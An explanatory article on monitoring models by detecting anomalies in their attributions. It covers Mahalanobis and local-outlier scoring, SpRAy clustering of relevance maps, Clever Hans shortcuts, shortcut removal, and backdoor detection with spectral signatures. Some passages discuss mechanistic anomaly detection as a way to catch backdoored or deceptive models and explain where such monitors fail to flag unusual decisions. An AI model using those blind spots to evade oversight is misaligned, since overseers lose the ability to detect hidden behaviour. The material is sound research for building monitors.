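# Detecting anomalies in a model's explanations rather than in its inputs

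## What does it mean to look for anomalies in explanations?

Anomaly detection in explanations is a way to monitor machine-learning models. For each decision, an engineer computes an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each input feature, internal component or reference example contributed to the model's output. Clustering or outlier detection over many of these lists then identifies decisions that the model made for unusual reasons, even when the input and output look ordinary. Researchers developed the idea on image classifiers in 2019, and since 2025 some have tried it on language models.

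Looking for anomalies in explanations is meant to catch a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, which ordinary testing can miss. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a paper on clinical speech data, describes two medical examples. Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some classifiers still recognised COVID-19 as well as before. Liu and colleagues detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of a collection of speech recordings. Researchers call relying on such cues a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. In machine learning, the signal is a feature that only happens to accompany the right answer in the training data.

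Measuring accuracy does not expose such a strategy. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, validation and test data often contain the same coincidences as the training data, so the model's accuracy stays high throughout development. Checking the inputs would not have helped either, since in normal use they are ordinary X-rays and recordings.

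### Four things to monitor

Once a model is in service, engineers usually have no correct answers to check its predictions against. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) focuses on the moment just before predictions reach users, when nobody can yet calculate accuracy. At that point, engineers can only compare new cases with old ones, which they can do in four places.

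An input monitor checks whether new data resemble the training data. An output monitor tracks the model's predictions or its confidence in them. An activation monitor compares the values that neurons or layers take while the model processes an input. Research on out-of-distribution detection, the search for inputs unlike the training data, relies heavily on outputs and activations, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats output-based and activation-based detectors as separate families. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes an activation monitor whose score measures how far a network's internal states on a new input depart from those on the training data.

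A monitor of attributions compares what each output depended on. Comparing activations is different, because a neuron can respond strongly to something that has no effect on the answer. Both kinds of comparison can be used for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging outputs that a model produces through unusual internal processes, without needing to understand those processes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) feed activations and attributions separately into the same outlier detectors.

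### How to compute an attribution

Take a model with input features $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and pick one of its outputs, say the score for "horse". An attribution over the input is then a list of $N$ numbers, one per feature. Gradient times input is the simplest recipe:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes. Multiplying it by the feature's value turns that rate into a contribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of future capital, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second. The second investment's gradient is almost ten times as large as the first's. But gradient times input gives contributions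 of \$105,000 from the first and \$10,000 from the second, which better explains where this capital came from.

Two other methods are common. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as an all-black image, to the actual input, and multiply the average by the difference between the two inputs. A feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its effect on the prediction when features are added one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes a version in which a feature not yet added takes its baseline value.

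These attribution methods can give different results for the same input. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) uses the example $f = x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$, which outputs 2 at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ at that point are (2, 2) with gradient times input, (1.33, 0.67) with integrated gradients and (1.5, 0.5) with Shapley values.

Unlike the first list, the last two add up to the output, which is useful for monitoring. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) note in *Explanation Shift* that if two inputs receive different predictions, their Shapley values must differ in at least one place, so a change in the outputs always changes the attributions. The attributions can also change when the distribution of predictions does not. In their example, the model is $f = x_1 + x_2$, and in the training data $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 while $x_2$ lies between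 1 and 2. If the two features swap ranges, the distribution of predictions stays the same, but the attributions swap too.

### Scoring how strange an attribution is

An outlier detector needs a trusted set of examples to define what is normal. As far as the engineer knows, the model works normally on these examples. The detector scores each new case by how far it departs from this set, and two scores are standard.

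The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average of the trusted set, in units of the set's own spread. For a point $a$, with $\mu$ the trusted mean and $\Sigma$ the trusted covariance matrix (which holds the variance of each coordinate and the correlations between them),

$$D(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The formula works on any list of numbers, so the same detector can run on inputs, activations or attributions.

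Its weakness is that it assumes one centre. If a model has two legitimate strategies and the trusted attributions form two separate clumps, a point in the empty space between them is close to the overall mean and gets a low score. The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing a point only with its neighbourhood. It finds the point's nearest neighbours in the trusted set, uses the distances to estimate the density around the point, and divides the neighbours' average density by the point's own. The result is near 1 when the point is about as crowded as its neighbours and well above 1 when it is in a sparser region. No single cut-off for outliers works everywhere, so the engineer has to choose one for each dataset.

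A detector's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its false positive rate is the share of normal cases it wrongly flags. Suppose two anomalous cases score 9 and 4, and three normal cases score 1, 2 and 5. The anomalous case scores higher in five of the six anomalous-normal pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Flagging every case that scores 4 or more catches both anomalies but also flags one normal case, for a false positive rate of one third. Raising the threshold to 6 removes the false positive but misses one anomaly. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, so an operator can't use it to work out how many false alarms to expect.

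### A model with a horse and a tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised many horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. A toy version of that classifier takes a horse signal $h$, a tag signal $t$ and the brightness $b$. It computes $f = \max(h, t)$ and ignores brightness. In the trusted images $h$ runs from 0.8 to 1, $t$ from 0 to 0.7 and $b$ from 0.4 to 0.6.

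Since $h$ is larger than $t$ in every trusted image, the output equals $h$. The gradient is 1 for the horse signal and 0 for the other two, and the attribution is always $(h, 0, 0)$.

Suppose there are two new images. Image A is (0.9, 0.2, 5), an extremely overexposed picture of a horse. Image B is (0.8, 0.85, 0.5), with normal brightness, a clear horse, and a tag slightly stronger than any in the trusted set. If the three signals vary evenly and independently over their trusted ranges, the Mahalanobis distances are as follows.

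| | Input (h, t, b) | Output | Attribution | Distance on inputs | Distance on attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trusted image | (0.9, 0.35, 0.5) | 0.9 | (0.9, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Image A | (0.9, 0.2, 5) | 0.9 | (0.9, 0, 0) | 78 | 0 |
| Image B | (0.8, 0.85, 0.5) | 0.85 | (0, 0.85, 0) | 3.02 | 15.6 |

Both outputs fall within the trusted range of 0.8 to 1, so neither looks anomalous. Measured by inputs, image A is an enormous outlier, although the model handled it like any other horse. Image B scores 3.02, barely above the highest possible score for a trusted image, 3.00. Measured by attributions, image A is exactly average, while image B, where the model's decision depends mainly on the tag, is far outside anything in the trusted set.

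The tag and brightness scores are zero on every trusted image, so they have no variance and $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The last column therefore uses only the horse score, which understates how odd image B is. A common alternative is to add a small constant to each variance. With a constant of 0.0001, image B's distance rises to about 86.

A monitor of inputs could still catch image B by a margin of 0.02, but that margin disappears with real images. If the picture had another hundred features that the model ignores, each following a normal distribution, the squared distance of an ordinary image would average about 103 and typically vary by about 14 between images. The tag and the slightly weak horse signal in image B add only about 6. The attributions would not change, because ignored features score zero.

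Monitoring activations also gives some sign of the anomaly. The same model can be written with one hidden neuron, as $f = h + \max(0, t-h)$. That neuron's activation is 0 on every trusted image and 0.05 on image B, but noise of the same size would hide the difference. The attribution changes more clearly, moving from the horse to the tag.

It is debatable whether that jump is a fair description. Erasing the tag from image B lowers the output only from 0.85 to 0.8, because the horse alone is almost enough to produce the original output. Shapley values with a zero baseline reflect this by splitting the credit, (0.4, 0.45, 0). This is close to the (0.45, 0.35, 0) they give for a trusted image with $h = 0.8$ and $t = 0.7$. So for the same model and image, B is a glaring anomaly under gradient times input but a mild one under Shapley values. An engineer setting up such a monitor first has to decide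 which kind of "reason" it should track.

### When attributions add nothing

Anyone who has the input and the model can compute the attribution, so it adds no information to them. Except in one important case, it does change the geometry, making some differences between cases smaller and others larger.

Let the model be linear, $f = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_N x_N + c$, with no weight equal to zero. Gradient times input gives $a_i = w_i x_i$, which is each input on a new scale. Write $W$ for the diagonal matrix of weights. The attributions have mean $W\mu$ and covariance $W \Sigma W$, where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ now belong to the inputs, and the squared Mahalanobis distance is

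$$(Wx - W\mu)^\top (W\Sigma W)^{-1} (Wx - W\mu) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

The weights cancel, so every case gets exactly the score it would have had on the raw inputs, and computing the explanations adds nothing. Rescaling does affect the local outlier factor, because it usually relies on plain distances, and features with large weights will count for more.

Choosing a different attribution method does not help. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients and several related methods give the same attributions on a linear model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) derives the same identity for a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal features. This version also covers Shapley values and holds when every method uses a matching baseline. The paper treats the perfect agreement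 as a check that the code works, and finds that the methods can disagree when the probe is nonlinear. A baseline other than zero only shifts all the attributions by the same amount, so the distance does not change.

Nearly linear models also occur in practice. Ancona and colleagues trained a shallow neural network to judge the sentiment of film reviews and found that it behaved almost linearly, with each word contributing regardless of its context. A Mahalanobis detector would gain little from using attributions for a network like that.

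Looking for anomalies in explanations rather than inputs helps for two reasons, and the toy model shows both. First, the model ignores some features. A feature with zero weight drops out of the attribution, so it can't cause false alarms, as with the brightness of image A. Second, the model is nonlinear, so the influence of one feature depends on the values of others, which is how the tag in image B could outweigh the other features.

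To measure an effect of nonlinearity, Mougan and colleagues generated two independent synthetic features, trained a model on a target equal to their product plus a little noise, and then drew 50,000 new samples in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. Tests on each feature separately detected no change, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, but tests on the features' Shapley values did, with p-values below $10^{-147}$. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of attributions, because with that many samples, a plain test of the correlation between the two inputs would also have detected the change. However, the engineer would have had to think of running that test, and with hundreds of features there are tens of thousands of pairs to test.

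### What the anomaly might be, and when to look for it

Clever Hans strategies, backdoors and deception are all cases of a model reaching an output for an unusual reason, but the requirements for detecting them differ.

A Clever Hans strategy arises by accident, and it is often common, because the model would only have learned a coincidence that was frequent in the training data. If the trusted set comes from the same data, it will contain the shortcut too, and an outlier detector will treat the shortcut as normal. For example, image B would no longer stand out if the trusted set included a few hundred images where the tag counts for more than the horse in the explanation. Clustering is better for finding these strategies, because a frequent shortcut forms its own group, which a person can inspect.

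A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Ordinary inputs seldom contain the trigger, so a clean trusted set is easier to obtain and an outlier score makes more sense. Deception is the hardest of these targets to study. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use backdoored models as stand-ins for deceptive ones, because researchers cannot reliably obtain models that deceive on their own.

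When to look for anomalies matters as much as where to look. An engineer can audit a whole dataset after the fact, with time to look through clusters and repair the data or the model. Alternatively, a monitor can flag single decisions at run time, before anyone acts on them, but this requires a threshold and someone to handle the alarms. Johnston and colleagues make a related distinction between offline detection, which evaluates a whole batch together, and online detection, which evaluates each case as it arrives, comparing it only with the trusted set. They consider offline detection adequate when occasional failures are tolerable and the detector can improve between batches. Online detection is necessary when even the first failure could be serious.

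Mougan and colleagues built an offline detector that trains a second classifier to distinguish the attributions of new data from those of held-out data similar to the training set. If that classifier does no better than chance, the batch as a whole shows no sign of a change in how the model uses its features. One strange decision among 50,000 would barely affect the result, so finding no change in the batch provides very little information about any single case in it.

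## How does spectral relevance analysis find a model's strategies?

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) can find shortcuts that are common enough to form their own group. Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed it in the study that showed the horse classifier relied on a source tag. An engineer computes a relevance map, an attribution over the image's pixels, for every image of a class. Spectral clustering then groups similar maps, and a person looks at examples from each cluster to judge whether the model has a good reason for its answers. The method works offline and needs no trusted set.

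### Dividing a prediction among the pixels

The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. At each step, LRP splits a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed. If neuron $i$ has activation $x_i$ and its connection to neuron $j$ in the next layer has weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$. Its relevance is the sum of its shares from all the neurons it feeds:

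$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$$

For example, an output neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and no bias receives contributions of 6 and −2, so its output is 4. LRP divides this 4 between the inputs as relevance. The first input gets (6/4) × 4 = 6. The second gets (−2/4) × 4 = −2, which is negative because that input lowered the output. The two scores add up to 4. Total relevance is the same in every layer (the conservation property), so the pixel scores add up to the model's output.

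Conservation does not settle how to divide the total, and LRP comes with several rules. For this neuron, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. The αβ-rule shares out the positive and negative contributions separately and multiplies them by two constants, α and β, that add up to 1. The results for the same neuron are quite different:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
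|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 8 | −4 | 4 |

Lapuschkin and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1 for a neural network that classifies images, and α = 1 and β = 0 for networks that play Atari games. For the horse classifier, which is not a neural network, they partly used a third variant, the ε-rule, which handles contributions that nearly cancel. For example, if a neuron with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 6 and −5.9, the basic rule would give its inputs scores of 60 and −59. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the scores moderate but means that relevance is no longer exactly conserved.

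One reason to prefer LRP to plain gradients is that it revealed a strategy they missed in a network trained on Breakout. In this game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. During training, the network learned to dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. LRP assigned relevance to the ball and, later in training, to the tunnel. The gradient maps highlighted the area around the ball, where a change would affect the output most, but never the tunnel.

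The clustering does not depend on LRP. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, presents SpRAy as a general algorithm that can also use maps from integrated gradients or from occlusion, which measures how the output changes when part of the input is hidden. The review adds only that the engineer should normalise the maps before clustering them.

### From relevance maps to clusters

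Lapuschkin and colleagues first shrink each map to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. LRP scores are shares of the model's output, so the sums still divide up that output, but more coarsely. Shrinking also gives maps of different shapes a common size and makes the clustering faster and more robust. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 produced much the same results.

The next step is to build a similarity graph with one node for each map. Each map is linked to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps, or about 7 for 1,000 images. The matrix $W$ records the links, with $w_{ij}$ equal to 1 if map $i$ or map $j$ is among the other's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. Some versions vary the weights of the links instead. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, for example, describes one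 that gives more similar neighbours a larger weight.

Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds each map's total number of links. The graph Laplacian is $L = D - W$, and it is useful because of what happens when you assign a number $v_i$ to every map:

$$v^\top L v = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} (v_i - v_j)^2$$

This expression is zero only if every two linked maps have the same number. In a connected graph, all the maps must then have the same number. If the graph has two separate pieces, each piece can have its own number. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ therefore equals the number of separate pieces.

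In their experiments on photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues use a normalised version, which has the same number of zeros:

$$L_{\text{sym}} = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$$

Its eigenvalues always lie between 0 and 2, which makes it possible to compare classes with different numbers of images.

Suppose there are five maps. Three of them are linked to one another, the other two are linked to each other, and no link joins the triple to the pair. Each map in the triple has two links and each map in the pair has one, so the normalised Laplacian consists of two blocks:

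$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the first block by (1, 1, 1) gives zero, so 0 is an eigenvalue. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0) or (1, 0, −1) gives 1.5 times the same vector, so 1.5 is an eigenvalue twice. Multiplying the second block by (1, 1) gives zero, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives 2 times the same vector, so its eigenvalues are 0 and 2. In order, the five eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 2. Two zeros come before the jump to 1.5, so there are two clusters.

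Real maps rarely separate so cleanly. If a weak link of weight 0.1 joined one map in the triple to one in the pair, the eigenvalues would be about 0, 0.06, 1.48, 1.5 and 1.96. The second eigenvalue is no longer zero, but the large jump still comes right after it. This jump is called the eigengap, and the number of eigenvalues before it is the number of clusters. The eigengap disappears when the groups overlap too much. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with samples from four bell curves whose centres are 2 apart. With a standard deviation of 0.2, four eigenvalues are zero. At 0.4, the four smallest are no longer all zero, but the gap is still clear. At 0.8, there is no distinct gap.

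To assign each map to a cluster, the engineer takes the eigenvectors for the smallest eigenvalues and reads off one coordinate per eigenvector for each map. In the five-map example without the faint link, the three maps in the triple share one point and the two in the pair share another, so any ordinary clustering algorithm can separate them. Many users also plot the maps in two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps similar items close together.

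### Four ways to recognise a horse

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested SpRAy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the statistics of small image patches and feeds them to a linear classifier. The two models recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

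The relevance maps showed that the two models had earned those scores in different ways. For the neural network, relevance fell mostly on horses and riders. For the Fisher vector classifier, it often fell on a source tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, because they came from the same online collection of horse photographs. Clustering the classifier's maps gave four strategies:

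- a horse and its rider
- the source tag in upright pictures
- hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition
- the source tag in wide pictures.

When the researchers then erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse. Across the test set, the classifier also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses with a tag than of those without one, while the network showed little difference. These tests are stronger evidence than the clusters because they measure the output directly and do not rely on LRP being right.

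Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag. The largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single cluster. Photographs counted as similar when they had similar colours and composition, and the tag covers too few pixels to have much effect on either. The neural network's relevance maps also formed a single cluster. Both models had processed the same photographs, so the separate clusters for the tag reflect the Fisher vector classifier's use of it, not just its presence in the data.

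The researchers also used the eigenvalues to help decide which classes to examine. They ranked all 20 classes by the second-smallest eigenvalue, since a low value suggests that the maps nearly fall into separate groups. Horse ranked first for the Fisher vector classifier, but fourth for the raw photographs and sixth for the neural network. Boat ranked second for the Fisher vector classifier, and the relevance in that class fell on the water. Distant boats received negative relevance because they covered some of the water.

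However, the researchers had already found the horse tag by inspecting individual maps, so recovering it showed only that SpRAy could find a known shortcut. SpRAy also found an unknown one in the neural network's maps for aeroplanes, which had unusually large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues. In one small cluster, relevance fell on the top and bottom edges of the image. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels along its border. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces plain blue strips, and the network had learned to treat them as a sign of an aeroplane. Nobody had noticed this when inspecting maps from all 20 classes by hand.

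Here the raw photographs did form clusters, such as planes in a clear sky and planes on the ground, but these did not show that the padding mattered. To check that it did, the researchers made the images square in five other ways, including mirroring the edges, cropping, and filling the strips with sky blue or random noise. On average, every alternative lowered the aeroplane score for pictures of aeroplanes, with noise lowering it most. In pictures without an aeroplane, adding strips of a suitable plain colour raised the score. Strips at the top and bottom had a larger effect than strips at the sides, as expected if the network had learned from photographs of the sky. Still, the network did not depend mainly on the padding to recognise aeroplanes, and the influence SpRAy had found, though real, was weaker than that of the horse tag.

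A test on video games showed a similar contrast between inputs and explanations. Lapuschkin and colleagues recorded neural networks playing Breakout and Video Pinball for about 95 seconds each. The game frames formed many small clusters, while the relevance maps formed fewer, more distinct ones, which the researchers could match to phases of play they had already identified by eye. In pinball, for instance, the network never used the flippers. It first steered the ball through one target four times to earn a bonus, then nudged the table so that the ball kept scoring.

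### Scaling up to a thousand classes

Reading eigenvalues by eye is manageable for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore automated more of the process in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*.

Anders and colleagues first checked whether a simpler monitor would be enough. They added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in an image dataset and trained a network on the result, which made the patch a possible shortcut. In a second version, they planted a backdoor by adding the patch to 10% of all the images and relabelling them as aeroplanes. An outlier detector for the networks' activations detected the backdoored images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but did barely better than chance on the shortcut images. Anders and colleagues suggest that this is because only the patch connects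 a backdoored image with its label, while the shortcut images do show aeroplanes. The experiment shows that an activation monitor can miss a shortcut, but not that relevance maps would have caught this one, since they tested SpRAy on other data.

Anders and colleagues' main change to SpRAy is to make fuller use of the spectral embedding, the coordinates that each map gets from the eigenvectors. They draw their t-SNE plots from the embedding instead of the similarity graph that Lapuschkin and colleagues used. The embedding already separates the groups, so the plots agree more closely with the clusters. They also use the embedding to compute a separability score, τ, which ranks classes by how distinct their clusters are.

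The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, a method for finding the directions in which groups differ most. For a given clustering, let $S_b$ measure how far the cluster centres lie from the overall average, and let $S_w$ measure how far the maps lie from their own cluster's centre. With a single direction $u$, the separability is

$$R = \max_u \frac{u^\top S_b\, u}{u^\top S_w\, u}$$

Suppose the embedding has one dimension and places four maps at 0, 1, 9 and 10. If we split them into a left and a right pair, the pairs have centres at 0.5 and 9.5, and the average of all four maps is 5. The squared distances from the centres to the average add up to 40.5, and those from the maps to their centres add up to 1, so the ratio is 40.5. If the maps were at 0, 4, 6 and 10 instead, the same split would give 18 divided by 16, or about 1.1.

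Anders and colleagues normalise this quantity and compute it for clusterings of the same class with different numbers of clusters. They average the results to get τ, so they don't have to decide in advance how many strategies the class contains.

On ImageNet, the "laptop" class had the highest τ because of a large cluster of almost identical pictures. They showed a computer from the same angle on a white background, with only the pattern on the lid changing. Other clusters pointed to a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, the heads of mannequins wearing stoles, and two different watermarks on pictures of cartons. Classes with a low τ could still have shortcuts.

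Anders and colleagues also clustered attributions from inside the network. LRP computes these before it reaches the pixels, so the engineer can stop at an intermediate layer and cluster the relevance of the neurons there. This can help when a shortcut has no fixed place or shape, or when two features occupy the same pixels. For example, a relevance map of a tissue sample can't show whether a pixel mattered because of its colour or because of the cell it belongs to, but separate neurons in a deeper layer may respond to each.

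The layer that best separated the clusters differed between classes. The suspicious feature was a repeated product picture for "laptop" and a grey border with a watermark for "mountain bike", and in both classes the clusters were most distinct at the input. For "swimming trunks", they were most distinct at an intermediate layer, and one cluster contained pictures of bare male torsos. The researchers conclude that more complex shortcuts separate best in deeper layers. That is plausible, but three classes are not much evidence for it.

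### Removing the shortcut

Once someone decides that a cluster represents a shortcut, the images in it are examples of the unwanted feature. Anders and colleagues use these images to correct the model with a procedure they call Class Artifact Compensation, which has two versions.

In the augmentative version, the engineer adds the feature to some images of every class and trains the model a little further. A watermark that appears on cars, dogs and horses no longer helps to identify horses, so the model has to rely on other features.

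The projective version blocks the feature inside the model and requires no further training. The engineer trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the feature from those of images without it. This yields a direction $v$, of length 1, along which the feature varies. An extra layer then replaces every activation $x$ with

$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)x + vv^\top z$$

where $z$ is the average activation of the clean images. The formula leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged and sets the component along $v$ to its normal value. If $v = (0, 1)$ and $z = (1, 1)$, an image with the feature and an activation of (2, 5) becomes (2, 1). A clean image at (3, 1.2) becomes (3, 1), which is almost the same.

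This assumes that nothing else the model needs lies along $v$. The correction also applies to every class, even though a shortcut for one class may be legitimate evidence for another. For example, mannequin heads should not count towards "stole", but they would be good evidence for a mannequin class.

Anders and colleagues tested the augmentative version on handwritten digits. They trained several networks on data in which a fifth of the images of one digit had a distinctive colour. The networks were about 99% accurate on similar test data, but when every test image had that colour, some were only 10% accurate, no better than guessing. After the correction, all of them did nearly as well on the coloured images as on ordinary ones.

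Results on a 100-class part of ImageNet were more mixed. When a jigsaw cutting pattern was added to every test image, an uncorrected model's accuracy collapsed, while a corrected model's recovered to about 50%. Adding the garbage truck watermark to every image barely affected either model, so there was little to correct. A feature can therefore form a distinct cluster without having much influence on the model's accuracy.

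Corrections made inside the network seemed to work better. For all four features tested, the corrected models were far more accurate than uncorrected ones when the researchers added the feature to every image. But they added it by shifting the activations along $v$, the direction they had used for the correction. High accuracy therefore only shows that the model ignores $v$, which may not be quite the same as the feature. As a separate check, relevance maps showed a clear drop in relevance for three of the features. For the fourth, a coloured pattern on pictures of ocarinas, relevance did not clearly drop across the whole pattern.

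SpRAy has since also been used to label data for correcting models. Many correction methods need to know which training images contain the shortcut, but such labels seldom exist. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* uses SpRAy to label whole clusters at once. In one example, half of the handwritten zeros are red and the rest are white, and the relevance maps form two clear groups, one for colour and one for shape. The study identifies no other broadly suitable tool except labelling by hand, although it finds that SpRAy works poorly with complex features and very small groups.

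### What can form a cluster

SpRAy can find a strategy only if it recurs, and the nearest-neighbour graph sets the minimum number of maps. If every map is linked to its $k$ nearest neighbours, a group of $k$ or fewer maps can't form a separate piece, because each member has at least one neighbour outside the group. In the five-map example, giving every map two neighbours would have connected the pair to the triple. With 1,000 images and seven neighbours each, a strategy needs at least eight images to form a separate piece, and in practice it will usually need more. SpRAy can still find a tag that appears on a fifth of all horse pictures, but it can't catch a single strange decision.

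A strategy can also be too common for SpRAy to single out. The method separates decisions with different explanations, so if a model uses the same shortcut on every image, there may be only one cluster. SpRAy can then only present that cluster, and a person has to notice what is wrong with it.

For example, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to distinguish 990 brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from 990 of healthy people. Skull-stripping, which removes everything but the brain from a scan, raised accuracy from 71% to 82%. Accuracy was still between 78% and 82% when the stripped scans were reduced to pure black and white, which erases the contrast between grey and white matter. The networks evidently relied on the brain's outline and volume and hardly at all on the texture of its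 tissue.

That conclusion rested mainly on the accuracy figures and on maps averaged over many scans. Clustering contributed little. For the network trained on ordinary stripped scans, the relevance maps did not form groups that matched patients and healthy people, which is understandable because stripping gives every scan an artificial outline. Clustering was more informative for a network trained on black-and-white scans that still included the skull. One of its clusters had relevance on the skull, where signs of Alzheimer's disease would not be expected.

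The maps also have to line up, because SpRAy compares them cell by cell. Suppose three maps each have all their relevance in a single cell, the first on a tag at the left, the second on the same tag at the right, and the third on a horse in the middle. Any two of these maps are √2 apart, so the two tag maps are no closer to each other than to the horse map. This probably explains why the horse tag produced two clusters, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. A tag in a random place on each picture might not have formed a cluster at all. Tinauer and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting every scan to a standard brain template, so each position corresponded to roughly the same part of the brain in every scan. Most photographs can't be fitted to a template like this, which is another reason to use attributions from intermediate layers.

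Finally, a person has to judge each cluster. In the "swimming trunks" class, the two most distinct clusters contained valid pictures of swimming trunks, and the cluster that revealed the shortcut, male torsos, ranked third. An automatic rule that removed the most distinct cluster would have deleted valid examples and kept the shortcut.

Specialists may also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. Tinauer and colleagues apply the term to the networks' reliance on brain volume, yet they also call volume a well-established feature. Doctors already use the shrinking of certain brain regions to help diagnose Alzheimer's disease. The relevance maps can't settle the disagreement, but data from elsewhere can help. On scans from the researchers' own local collections, the network trained on stripped scans lost about nine percentage points of accuracy, while the one trained on whole scans did as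 well as before. Stripping had also shifted the measured brain volumes in the local scans relative to the original ones, which may partly explain the drop.

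## Does clustering explanations reliably expose unknown shortcuts?

Clustering has exposed some shortcuts that nobody was looking for, such as the padding in the aeroplane pictures, but the evidence doesn't show that it does so reliably. We can't tell from such discoveries how many other shortcuts SpRAy missed in the same model. To measure that, researchers have to plant shortcuts themselves, and few have then clustered the explanations. Most controlled studies have instead tested whether a person could spot a shortcut by looking at a single explanation. Their results still matter for clustering, because a shortcut that leaves no trace in the individual maps can't form a cluster. A feature that stands out in every map may also form a cluster even if the model ignores it.

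### The same patch as a backdoor and as a shortcut

When Anders and colleagues added a grey patch to small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, an outlier detector for activations found it perfectly as a backdoor but hardly at all as a shortcut. The detector was spectral signatures, a method that Tran and colleagues had developed to find backdoors. It takes all training images with the same label and finds the direction $v$, of length 1, along which their activations vary most. An image's score is the squared distance of its activation $a_i$ from the average $\bar a$, measured along that direction:

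$$s_i = \big((a_i - \bar a) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Suppose eight images are labelled "aeroplane" and each has two activations. One activation depends on the patch. The other depends on the rest of the picture and is −3 in half the images and 3 in the other half. Two images have the patch, one from each half. If the patch raises its activation from 0 to 1, the images vary most along the other activation. Every image then scores 9, and the detector does no better than chance. If the patch raises its activation from 0 to 10, the images vary most along the patch activation. The patched images then score 56.25 and the rest score 6.25, so the detector separates them perfectly.

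A backdoor patch needs a large effect because it has to override everything else in the picture, whereas the network could recognise the aeroplanes in the shortcut data without the patch. A patched dog labelled "aeroplane" is also unusual for its class, and Anders and colleagues note that spectral signatures detect such unusual images rather than the patch itself.

The poor score on the shortcut may therefore be because the detector overlooked it or because the network hardly learned it. To find out which, one could add the patch to pictures of other classes and count how many the network then classifies as aeroplanes.

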